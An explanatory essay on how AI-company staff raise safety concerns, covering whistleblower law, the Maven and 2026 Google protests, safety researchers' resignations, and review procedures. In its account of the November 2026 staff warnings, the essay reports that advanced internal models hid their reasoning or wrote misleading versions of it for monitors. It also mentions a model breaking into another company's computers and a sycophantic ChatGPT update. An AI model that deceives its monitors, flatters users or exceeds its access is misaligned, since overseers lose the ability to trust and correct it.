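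The public still doesn't know which rules OpenAI thinks each researcher broke, what information was involved, whether anything confidential reached an outsider, or what the researchers' managers had approved. The researchers may have leaked something serious, or OpenAI may have used minor breaches as an excuse to remove people whose outside contacts had become inconvenient. Or the researchers may have kept up informal habits that OpenAI had accepted during a hectic investigation but later stopped accepting. This last explanation would fit most of what both sides have said, including the researchers' complaint that nobody knows what is allowed, but it is only a guess.

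The dismissals probably made other employees more reluctant to speak. An engineer at OpenAI who is thinking of calling METR knows that three people lost their jobs after talking to outside experts, but she doesn't know why. A good reason kept secret gives her as much cause to worry as a bad one. OpenAI may be withholding its reason to protect trade secrets or the researchers' privacy, but it could still ask someone independent to examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. It could also write clear rules for working with outside evaluators, as the three researchers asked.

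Such rules are becoming more urgent. On September 12, less than three weeks before the dismissals became public, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. These evaluators will talk to OpenAI's staff every day, and staff will need to know what they are allowed to share.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and requested answers by November 13. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models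 to ship on time.

If this account is right, the two employees told people with the power to act, and the executives prioritized the schedule, so the employees didn't need a hotline. A procedure like the nuclear regulator's might have helped more, because it would have required someone to explain in writing why the schedule mattered more than the monitoring.

### The law in December 2026

Legal protection matters because employees can't rely only on their company's promises. In the United States, the most specific protection comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power.

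The whistleblower section protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

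Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. If an employee sues for retaliation, she has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This high standard helps employees a good deal, because companies rarely write down that they dismissed someone for speaking up.

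AIWI judges that OpenAI's policy meets the law's core requirements, but the policy doesn't mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors or a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without having written them into the policy. The company also seems to let every employee use the anonymous channel, which is more than the law requires.

SB 53 would not protect the chatbot engineer. The Act doesn't cover her company because it licenses its model from a larger developer, and a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot isn't a catastrophe as the Act defines it. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

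She might have a case under that law. A separate Californian law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, gives companies extra duties toward users they know to be minors. For example, the chatbot must regularly remind them that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Because these duties depend on what the company knows, and the engineer's report could give it that knowledge, a cynical manager would have a legal reason to discourage her from writing it.

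The three OpenAI researchers probably did the kind of work that SB 53 covers. But METR and Redwood Research aren't among the recipients the Act lists, so talking to them would not by itself count as a protected report. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had raised a catastrophic risk with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI's policy has a similar limit. It lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company first, but its examples are all public bodies, such as Congress, the SEC and the attorney general. OpenAI still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

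European law protects more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches. It covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and volunteers as well as current staff. A company with 50 or more workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the person who made the report then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report.

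The directive also sometimes protects people who go to the press. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, an employee may be protected if she reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also be protected if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead someone to destroy evidence. In other circumstances, she may have no protection. An engineer in Dublin could therefore be legally protected for telling a journalist something that her colleague in San Francisco would tell at her own risk. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so it wouldn't help someone whose company was doing something dangerous but legal.

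Senators introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company hasn't broken any law. The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which urges Congress to strengthen it. Koch leads AIWI, so he is an advocate as well as an expert. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, and supporters will then have to reintroduce it.

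A federal law could also remove protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed a similar law that covered the whistleblower section of SB 53, safety staff in California would lose their best protection unless the federal law replaced it.

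Older federal laws leave large gaps. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report violations of securities law, so it would protect someone who reported a danger to teenagers only if the company had, for example, misled its investors about it. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. AIWI points out that an employee who reports internally first, as most companies ask, doesn't have that protection yet.

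Even where a law clearly applies, retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite the disputed dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. A court could order both sides to hand over documents and then rule, but this can take years, and most employees can't go that long without a salary or a reference.

By then the company would have long since launched the product. A court can award the engineer compensation or reinstate her, but it can't decide for her whether the chatbot was ready for teenagers. If the company has closed her case in its reporting channel and she still wants to affect the launch, she will need the support of colleagues or have to refuse to work on the product.

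## Petitions, refusals and resignations

Suppose Compliance has closed the engineer's case and the launch is going ahead. She writes a letter asking the company to delay the launch until there is an age check, and invites her colleagues to sign it. The managers already know what she thinks, so her signature adds little. Thirty more signatures would show them how many employees they would be overruling and might lose.

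The first signatures on a letter are the hardest to get, because few people want to be one of only three names. An engineer organizing a letter could promise to deliver it only if at least 20 people sign, so that no one has to confront managers with just a few others.

Ignoring the letter could harm the company. Work slows down if the signers refuse to do it or quit. Good candidates may turn down job offers. Publicity can put off customers and attract the attention of investors and legislators.

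Suppose the managers expect the warmer chatbot to earn an extra $2 million in its first year. The four engineers who understand its memory system say they will quit if it launches without an age check. Replacing them would cost $600,000, and the resulting three-month delay would cost another $500,000. Managers who cared only about money would still rather launch than cancel, since the company would come out $900,000 ahead. But if an age check would reduce sales by only $400,000, they would do better to add it and keep the engineers. These figures are invented, but they suggest that staff are more likely to get a product changed than cancelled, unless it is worth little to the company.

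### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman describes how people respond when an organisation gets worse. He calls leaving "exit" and trying to change the organisation from within "voice". Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes people slower to leave and more willing to argue.

Exit works if losing people hurts the organisation and its managers still have time to respond. But they learn little from it about what went wrong. If the four engineers leave without explaining, the managers may think a rival offered them more money.

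Staff who voice objections can explain the problem, and managers take objections more seriously from people who could leave. But people who can easily leave may not bother to argue. Hirschman also predicted that those who care most about quality will often be the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics just when it needs them.

Loyalty can help by keeping those critics in the organisation long enough to be heard. A loyal employee's threat to resign is also more alarming, because her managers know she would rather stay. But loyalty can also keep people in their jobs after arguing has stopped working. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and didn't resign. He thought that the more harm an organisation can do, the easier it is for its members to believe they must stay to prevent something worse. Leaving also doesn't free them from the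 harm, since an engineer who quits the chatbot company may still have a daughter who uses the chatbot.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Most Google employees found out in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. A group of engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win more sensitive military work, and about a dozen people resigned.

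In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later Pichai published a set of AI Principles, which listed weapons among the applications Google would not pursue. He added that the company would keep working with the military in other areas.

Google's staff had combined a protest letter, signed by 4,000 people, with a dozen resignations. The resignations themselves hardly mattered to a company with some 85,000 employees, but they suggested that the letter's signers might leave too. Giving in was also fairly cheap. Executives told staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, although Google had hoped it would lead to much more.

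The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that Liz O'Sullivan left her job at one of them, Clarifai, over the project. Google's staff had changed their own company's conduct, which was all they had asked for, but they hadn't stopped anyone from using AI to analyse drone footage.

Google employees' next success came in 2019, against the company's outside advisory council on AI. More than 2,400 of them signed a petition to remove one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past comments they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Google scrapped the whole council, saying it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment".

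The petition shows how much power the staff had at the time, but it may not have made Google's AI any safer. The council could only advise, and KQED reports that O'Sullivan was wary of boards whose suggestions a company can ignore. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on the council, believed that Google wanted real advice and that the council's political diversity made sense. If she was right, the employees deprived Google of a source of criticism.

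### Google returns to military work

Google later became less tolerant of employee activists. In November 2019 it fired four, accusing them of breaking its data security rules. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Next Web reports that Google also fired the leaders of the AI ethics team it had set up after Maven, though Google maintained that one of them, Timnit Gebru, had resigned.

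Google's military business grew, and in 2022 the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its AI Principles after less than seven years, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Because the pledge was only a company policy, Google could remove it without asking the people who had campaigned for it.

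By April 2026 Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google can't monitor how customers use its AI on classified networks, which are cut off from the internet. The company would have to trust the Pentagon not to use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This was a good argument that didn't depend on opposing military work in general. Microsoft had admitted to a similar limit on its monitoring a year earlier.

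The letter became public on April 27, and Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports. A spokesperson described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. It allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful governmental purpose", according to The Next Web. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract the next day, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026).

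Some staff in Britain then turned to a union. Fortune (2026) reports that Communication Workers Union members at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, a figure that excludes staff outside the union. They wanted to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. In May the union announced that management would discuss recognition (Communication Workers Union, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

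The talks were about whether Google would bargain with the union, and the company doesn't seem to have changed the Pentagon deal since. But a recognised union could negotiate an agreement that let employees refuse military projects, which Google would find harder to drop than the page of principles that followed the Maven campaign. In Britain, though, recognition normally covers pay, hours and holidays, so the union would have to persuade Google to negotiate over which customers it serves.

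### When do campaigns succeed?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and employees in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He concluded that the campaigns' successes depended on a coherent shared culture and on strong bargaining power, which staff had because companies were competing for a small number of people with the right skills. His account implies that staff would lose influence if they became divided or easier to replace.

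*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, examines a decade of worker activism over AI. It divides harm reporting into three steps: workers identify a harm, someone decides what to do about it, and the organisation responds. Workers usually protest because they disagree with the decision or had no part in it.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also describe three grounds on which workers claim a say. Some are subject to the system, such as a driver whose shifts an algorithm sets. Some want control over what their labour produces, as the Maven engineers did. Others know the system closely, as the chatbot engineer does from reading the logs. Her knowledge gives managers a reason to listen, but they can still overrule her if she has no bargaining power.

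Neither study can give a success rate for staff campaigns. Both rely on actions that became public, so they omit petitions that stalled after a few signatures and refusals that managers quietly accepted. Campaigns also tend to start where staff already expect some influence. Belfield's explanation is plausible, but he was writing soon after staff had won several prominent victories.

The largest revolt at an AI company came later, when employees sought to restore a chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

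| Campaign | Staff involved | What giving in would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | About 4,000 signers and a dozen resignations | A small contract, and hopes of larger ones | Google let the contract lapse |
| Google, advisory council (2019) | More than 2,400 signers | Some embarrassment | Google dissolved the council |
| OpenAI, Altman's dismissal (2023) | More than 700 of about 770 employees | The directors' decision, and most of their seats | Altman returned |
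| Google, classified work (2026) | More than 600 signers | A Pentagon deal, and possibly the government's goodwill | Google signed the deal |

Belfield's two conditions fit these cases fairly well. OpenAI's staff were almost unanimous, and they could easily have carried out their threat because they had jobs waiting at Microsoft. Roughly 5% of Google's employees signed the Maven letter, but well under 1% signed the one in 2026. Google had also cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, which suggests it was less worried about losing people. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two campaigns and finds that employees' leverage now appears limited.

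Giving in to staff had also become riskier. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Fortune reports, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google's managers could see that refusing might lose the company much more than one contract.

The OpenAI revolt also shows that staff power doesn't always make a company more careful. OpenAI's board existed partly to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and employees who owned shares had a financial reason to want Altman back. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss him, it could hardly use its authority when nearly the whole staff opposed it.

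### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence and can improve itself. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be responsible.

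Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a specific breach. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected competition to make companies cut corners. He had worked there for only four months, so he knew less about the company than a long-serving employee would. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Giving them up makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, although he kept his shares in OpenAI.

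Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, that is, making sure it does what people want. He considered the risk from current models low, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

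Hubinger was speaking for himself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered requests for comment, and that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views by the next day. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him, and that month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator for it. The resignation gave the two sponsors publicity but probably didn't prompt the bill. Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, and in July more than 1,000 technology employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

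David Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from launch to launch too quickly to take proper care. He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear plants have.

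Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. The method worked fairly well for the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI could withdraw within days, but it is much less suited to a model that breaks into another company's computers. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. This is compatible with Robinson's complaint, because a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still have a worse failure next time.

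*Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

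The sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't show what share of the staff agreed with them. But they described problems at two competing companies, so their account is harder to explain as one team's grievance. Some had not resigned, and people who still work at a company can describe its current models, whereas Coxon's and Robinson's knowledge will soon be out of date.

OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining for one recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This matters to staff considering a petition, because if they asked only for a halt to public releases, the company could agree and keep using the model for its own research.

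### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks that employees who put safety first should leave. On October 8, 2026, Bengio (2026), in *Bengio*, addressed an open letter to researchers at the leading companies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies are building systems that nobody knows how to control, and no risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
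2. Safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough.
3. Shareholders, profits and fear of rivals keep chief executives from stopping, and governments won't regulate in time.
4. People can do more good elsewhere, at organisations that are trying to build safe AI and need staff.
5. So people who put safety first should leave.

Events in 2026 partly support the claims about the companies. Hubinger concedes that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and AI companies asked for a coordinated slowdown partly because none of them wanted to slow down alone. The claim about doing more good elsewhere is harder to assess. Bengio founded one of the alternatives, the nonprofit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million, so he is recruiting as well as advising. It is also too early to know whether LawZero's approach will work.

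The argument also has a gap, because the companies could be more dangerous without safety staff even if those staff are failing to slow the race enough. Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all employees' access to information and resources.

The case for staying is that insiders who object can sometimes stop a bad launch, as OpenAI's researchers helped to do with GPT-6.1 Astra. The people most willing to leave over safety are probably also the most willing to object. If they leave, the company will replace them with people who worry less, and more bad launches will get through. Hirschman predicted this for organisations that lose their best critics.

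Suppose that six of a company's 20 safety reviewers would object to a dangerous launch, but all six leave and are replaced. If each replacement has a one in ten chance of being someone who would object, there is about a 53% chance (0.9^6) that none of the 20 reviewers would object to the launch.

But the calculation matters only if objections change decisions. If executives would go ahead as readily over six reviewers' objections as over none, the six lose little by leaving and may do some good by explaining why they left. Robinson had helped with 12 launches and concluded that the problem was the company's culture. A reviewer who has won several arguments has more reason to stay than one who has lost them all.

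The argument for leaving is also stronger for researchers who make models more capable than for people who test or review them. Coxon helped make models more capable, so when he left, the companies lost labour on the work he objected to. Any replacement would take time to find and may be less able. Robinson wrote safety reports, and his successor may write weaker ones.

*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They think that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Joe Benton left for METR, where he lost some inside knowledge but can examine several companies without depending on any of them for his salary. This seems better than leaving the field, provided that the companies keep giving METR access.

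Resigning can also make things worse, depending on where people go next. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and in 2021 started a company that became one of OpenAI's main competitors. They may have made the industry more careful, but they also added another company competing to develop AI.

An employee who stays may repeat the mistake of Hirschman's officials, because she can always tell herself that her presence will matter at the next launch. Bengio writes that he fell into motivated reasoning himself, believing what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved. One protection is for the employee to decide in advance what would make her leave, such as executives overruling the reviewers twice without giving written reasons, and to tell a friend outside the company. If that happened and she stayed, she would have to explain why to her friend.

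### Who elected the employees?

Staff activism can also give employees too much power. Voters elect the government that runs the Pentagon, and shareholders elect Google's directors, but nobody elected the 4,000 employees who opposed Project Maven. If engineers can decide which lawful policies a government may carry out, a small, well-paid group has a power that other citizens lack. The campaign against James raises a similar worry, because her critics wanted to exclude her partly for views on which voters disagree.

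One reply to the objection that dissenting staff are unelected is that refusing to work is different from governing. An engineer who won't analyse drone footage controls only her own labour, and the Pentagon found other contractors. Executives aren't elected either, and their decisions have much larger effects. Coxon used the democratic argument against the companies, writing that a gamble of this size shouldn't start in "a private company's Slack". He wanted governments, not researchers, to have more say over AI.

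The objection is more serious when the government has no other supplier. If only two or three companies can build a system that a country needs for its defence, a few hundred specialists could come close to having a veto. They would owe the public a better reason than their own politics. The Google letter of 2026 gave one when it pointed out that the company couldn't monitor classified use. Legislators might want to know that whatever they think of the military. Secret sabotage is much harder to defend than open refusal, because the people in charge can't respond to an objection they don't know about.

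The chatbot engineer's letter hardly raises this problem, because she is asking her own employer for an age check and the managers can still refuse. The teenagers the check would protect can't vote, own no shares in the company and don't know that anyone is discussing them.

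## How companies combine these safeguards

In her letter, the engineer asks managers to reverse a decision they have already made. The company could have used her information much more easily if the reviewers had heard it before they approved the launch. Reviewers are more likely to hear such information in time if companies make employees' objections part of the assessment and the review.

### Where objections can enter the process

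The product manager confirms the assessment form on behalf of the whole team, so a reviewer can't tell whether everyone agrees with it. The easiest change would be to add a field for minority views, where anyone on the team can record a disagreement. This takes a few minutes, though lawyers may dislike having the disagreement in writing. No leading AI company seems to have published a form with such a field. Microsoft's comes closest, but its space for comments is for reviewers.

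An empty field would prove little, because people leave fields empty out of fear, haste or indifference. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that research on responsible AI (RAI) forms and procedures has mainly studied "champions", the employees who already care. It is harder to get everyone else to do more than tick boxes. The paper proposes "sticky stories", memorable accounts of an AI system hurting someone, and reports that they engaged other staff better in an evaluation with practitioners. A company could also replace the optional field with a compulsory question, such as "Who uses the current version, and how do you know?"

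Reviewers can also question engineers without their managers present, rather than depend on what the product manager wrote. Four half-hour conversations take only two hours of a reviewer's time. The bigger drawback is a possible loss of goodwill, since product managers may feel that someone is checking up on them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. It gives the chipmaker NVIDIA credit for interviewing its engineering teams about early warning signs of risk, but doesn't report whether managers attend the interviews.

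An objection can still get lost after someone raises it. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, and the people who approved it may have heard only a vague version. If a named person has to answer each objection in writing, she has to find out what it is. This takes an hour or so. Wong suggests that anyone designing a company procedure should ask how people can contest its decisions, because people are more likely to accept a procedure as legitimate if they can take part in it and see how it works.

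The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives written decisions to staff who dissent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar process for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It suggests that internal auditors hear the objections, and warns that fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using existing channels. Among AI companies, Anthropic documents its findings on reported breaches and OpenAI records why it considers a model's risk acceptable, but neither seems to promise a reasoned reply to the employee who objected.

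A good answer is of little use if nobody can act on it. With a defined stop authority, everyone knows before the week of the launch who can halt a product and on what grounds, but some harmless launches will be late. OpenAI's board committee has the clearest power of this kind. Companies in general are better at writing down how they approve a model than who may challenge the approval. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the 12 companies at least 50% for their rules on whether to proceed, but gave seven 10% or less for having people whose job is to challenge management.

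Directors who can stop a launch also need a way to hear about problems that executives would rather not mention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the most detailed published arrangement. Internal reviewers critique risk reports they didn't write, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must pass these critiques to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board also gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate.

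This takes up directors' time, and a long list of minor complaints could hide a serious one. The reviewers' criticism may also come too late, because the board normally receives it after the two executives have approved the report. The board itself has to approve only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

All these people work for the company or are responsible for it, which is a reason to bring in outside evaluators and let staff talk to them freely. Doing so raises the risk of leaks, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows that staff can lose their jobs when the rules on outside contacts are unclear.

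All 12 companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has improved on this since Stelling and colleagues scored it. Under the February 2026 version of its policy, outside reviewers may publish their disagreements and complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there.

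Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. It expects to spend some time answering the reviewers' questions, but this gives them much less access than letting them talk to any employee they choose. OpenAI has promised evaluators broader access, but no AI company seems to have published rules that protect staff from being fired for speaking to evaluators.

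### Microsoft's channel for technology concerns

Microsoft created a new reporting channel after the Guardian found information that the company's first review of its work for the Israeli military had missed. In a November 5, 2025 message published by GeekWire, Brad Smith told employees that they could now report concerns about how Microsoft develops and deploys its technology. They can do this in a new section of the company's Integrity Portal called "Trusted Technology Review". The portal already took reports about workplace behavior, legal and ethical problems, and security.

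Microsoft employees can report anonymously and check the status of a report later. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* explains that the Trusted Technology group runs the reporting channel, follows up on reports and sends them to staff who can act on them. Microsoft planned to include the channel in its annual training for all employees in the financial year that began in July 2026.

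Smith announced in the same message that Microsoft was strengthening its review of contracts that need extra human rights checks. The two changes complement each other because reviewers see a contract before anyone has used the product, while the engineers who support the customer find out afterwards what it is used for. Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This could matter a lot because the employees who know the most about a sensitive project may hold a foreign government's clearance that limits what they can say about it.

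If the channel had existed in early 2025, someone who worked on the Israeli account could have used it to report mass surveillance of phone calls, which Microsoft's terms forbid. But employees might not have used it. Microsoft dismissed several protesters for misconduct that year, and their colleagues may have concluded that raising concerns internally was also risky.

The channel also covers only practices that may violate Microsoft's policies, so an employee who thinks a policy is itself harmful, as Meta's chatbot standards were, has no violation to report.

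Microsoft hasn't explained whether a report can reopen a review or suspend a contract. It also doesn't seem to have published how many reports the channel has received, or whether any changed a decision.

### The companion chatbot in a combined process

Suppose the chatbot company adopts all these arrangements before anyone starts work on the warmer version. The product manager fills in the assessment and copies "adults" from her plan. She answers the new question about who uses the current version by writing that the terms of service forbid anyone under 18. A careful reviewer would notice that this rule is not evidence of who actually uses the chatbot.

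Deng and colleagues found that practitioners increasingly work with customer service teams to bring user-reported incidents into formal audits. At the chatbot company, the support staff might have a dozen messages from parents who found the app on a child's phone. The engineer could mention the homework questions in the field for minority views, but she leaves it blank because she sits next to the product manager.

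Two weeks later, a reviewer talks to each of the four engineers alone and asks who uses the chatbot. The engineer tells him about the homework questions and the traffic after school. The reviewer now knows that teenagers use the chatbot, and the team still has time to change the design.

The reviewer asks the data team to examine 400 accounts, and 70 of them appear to belong to people under 18. The objection then rests on a count that anyone can check, so he doesn't need to quote the engineer who prompted it, and her identity matters much less.

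He writes that about one user in six may be a child and that the assessment covers only adults. The product manager, who has five working days to reply, proposes adding an age check after the launch. The reviewers reject this, so under the company's rules the launch stays blocked unless a vice president overrides them in writing and sends a copy to the board. The vice president reads the figure, considers that the directors would see it too, and accepts a six-week delay for the age check.

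During the delay, an outside child psychologist tests the chatbot and talks to any staff she chooses. One designer mentions that the team once removed a reminder to take a break because it made conversations shorter. He hadn't thought of this as an ethical concern and wouldn't have reported it. The psychologist recommends bringing the reminder back.

The company releases the warmer version to adults who pass the age check. It then has to decide how to treat the users it now knows are teenagers. California's law on companion chatbots gives it extra duties toward them.

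The process could still have failed if all four engineers had answered "adults" to protect the schedule, or if the vice president had cared more about a rival's launch than about the board.

### How much does dissent add?

Suppose the assessment and the launch review each catch half of all harmful launches, and dissent catches 40%. If the three are independent, a launch that gets past one is no more likely to get past the others. Without dissent, 25% of harmful launches would go ahead (0.5 × 0.5). Adding dissent would reduce that to 15% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6).

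Reviewers often read the same form that the product team filled in. If they therefore miss 90% of what the assessment missed, 45% of harmful launches (0.5 × 0.9) slip through without dissent and 27% (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6) with it. The reviewers can still catch half of all harmful launches, but the assessment already caught nearly all of those.

| Situation | Slip through without dissent | Slip through with dissent |
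|---|---|---|
| Reviewers gather their own evidence | 25% | 15% |
| Reviewers rely on the form | 45% | 27% |
| Reviewers rely on the form, and staff know little beyond it | 45% | 40.5% |

Of every 100 harmful launches, dissent stops an extra 10 if the review is independent and an extra 18 if the reviewers rely on the form. So dissent is most useful where the review is weak, but only if staff know something the form omits. In the last row of the table, where they mostly don't, employees still catch 40% of harmful launches overall, but only 10% of those that both the assessment and the review missed. For example, an engineer who knows the chatbot's users only from the product plan can't tell a reviewer who has read the same plan anything new about them.

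The table also shows why a company shouldn't rely on brave employees to make up for a bad review. Reviewers who gather their own evidence reduce the share that gets through from 45% to 25% even if nobody objects, a slightly larger reduction than dissent achieves alone. Private interviews help in both ways, because they give reviewers new evidence and give engineers an easy chance to object.

### Most objections will be wrong

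Most launches are harmless, so even employees with good judgement will raise many false alarms. Suppose a company makes 500 launches a year and 10 of them are harmful. If staff object to 4 of the 10 and to 5% of the other 490, which is about 25, then about one in seven of their 29 or so objections is right.

Those are decent odds if the harm could be serious, but the assessment or the review would have caught some of the four anyway. On the earlier figures, dissent prevents one extra harmful launch a year if the reviewers gather their own evidence, and 1.8 if they rely on the form. The company therefore has to deal with 16 to 29 objections for each extra harmful launch it stops. If each objection costs $5,000 to look into, the total is roughly $80,000 to $140,000, probably less than defending one serious lawsuit would cost.

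Delaying launches can burden a company much more than investigating objections. If every objection held up a launch for a week, the 25 false alarms would delay product teams by almost half a year in total. Colleagues would soon resent anyone who objected, and some employees would keep quiet to avoid causing another delay.

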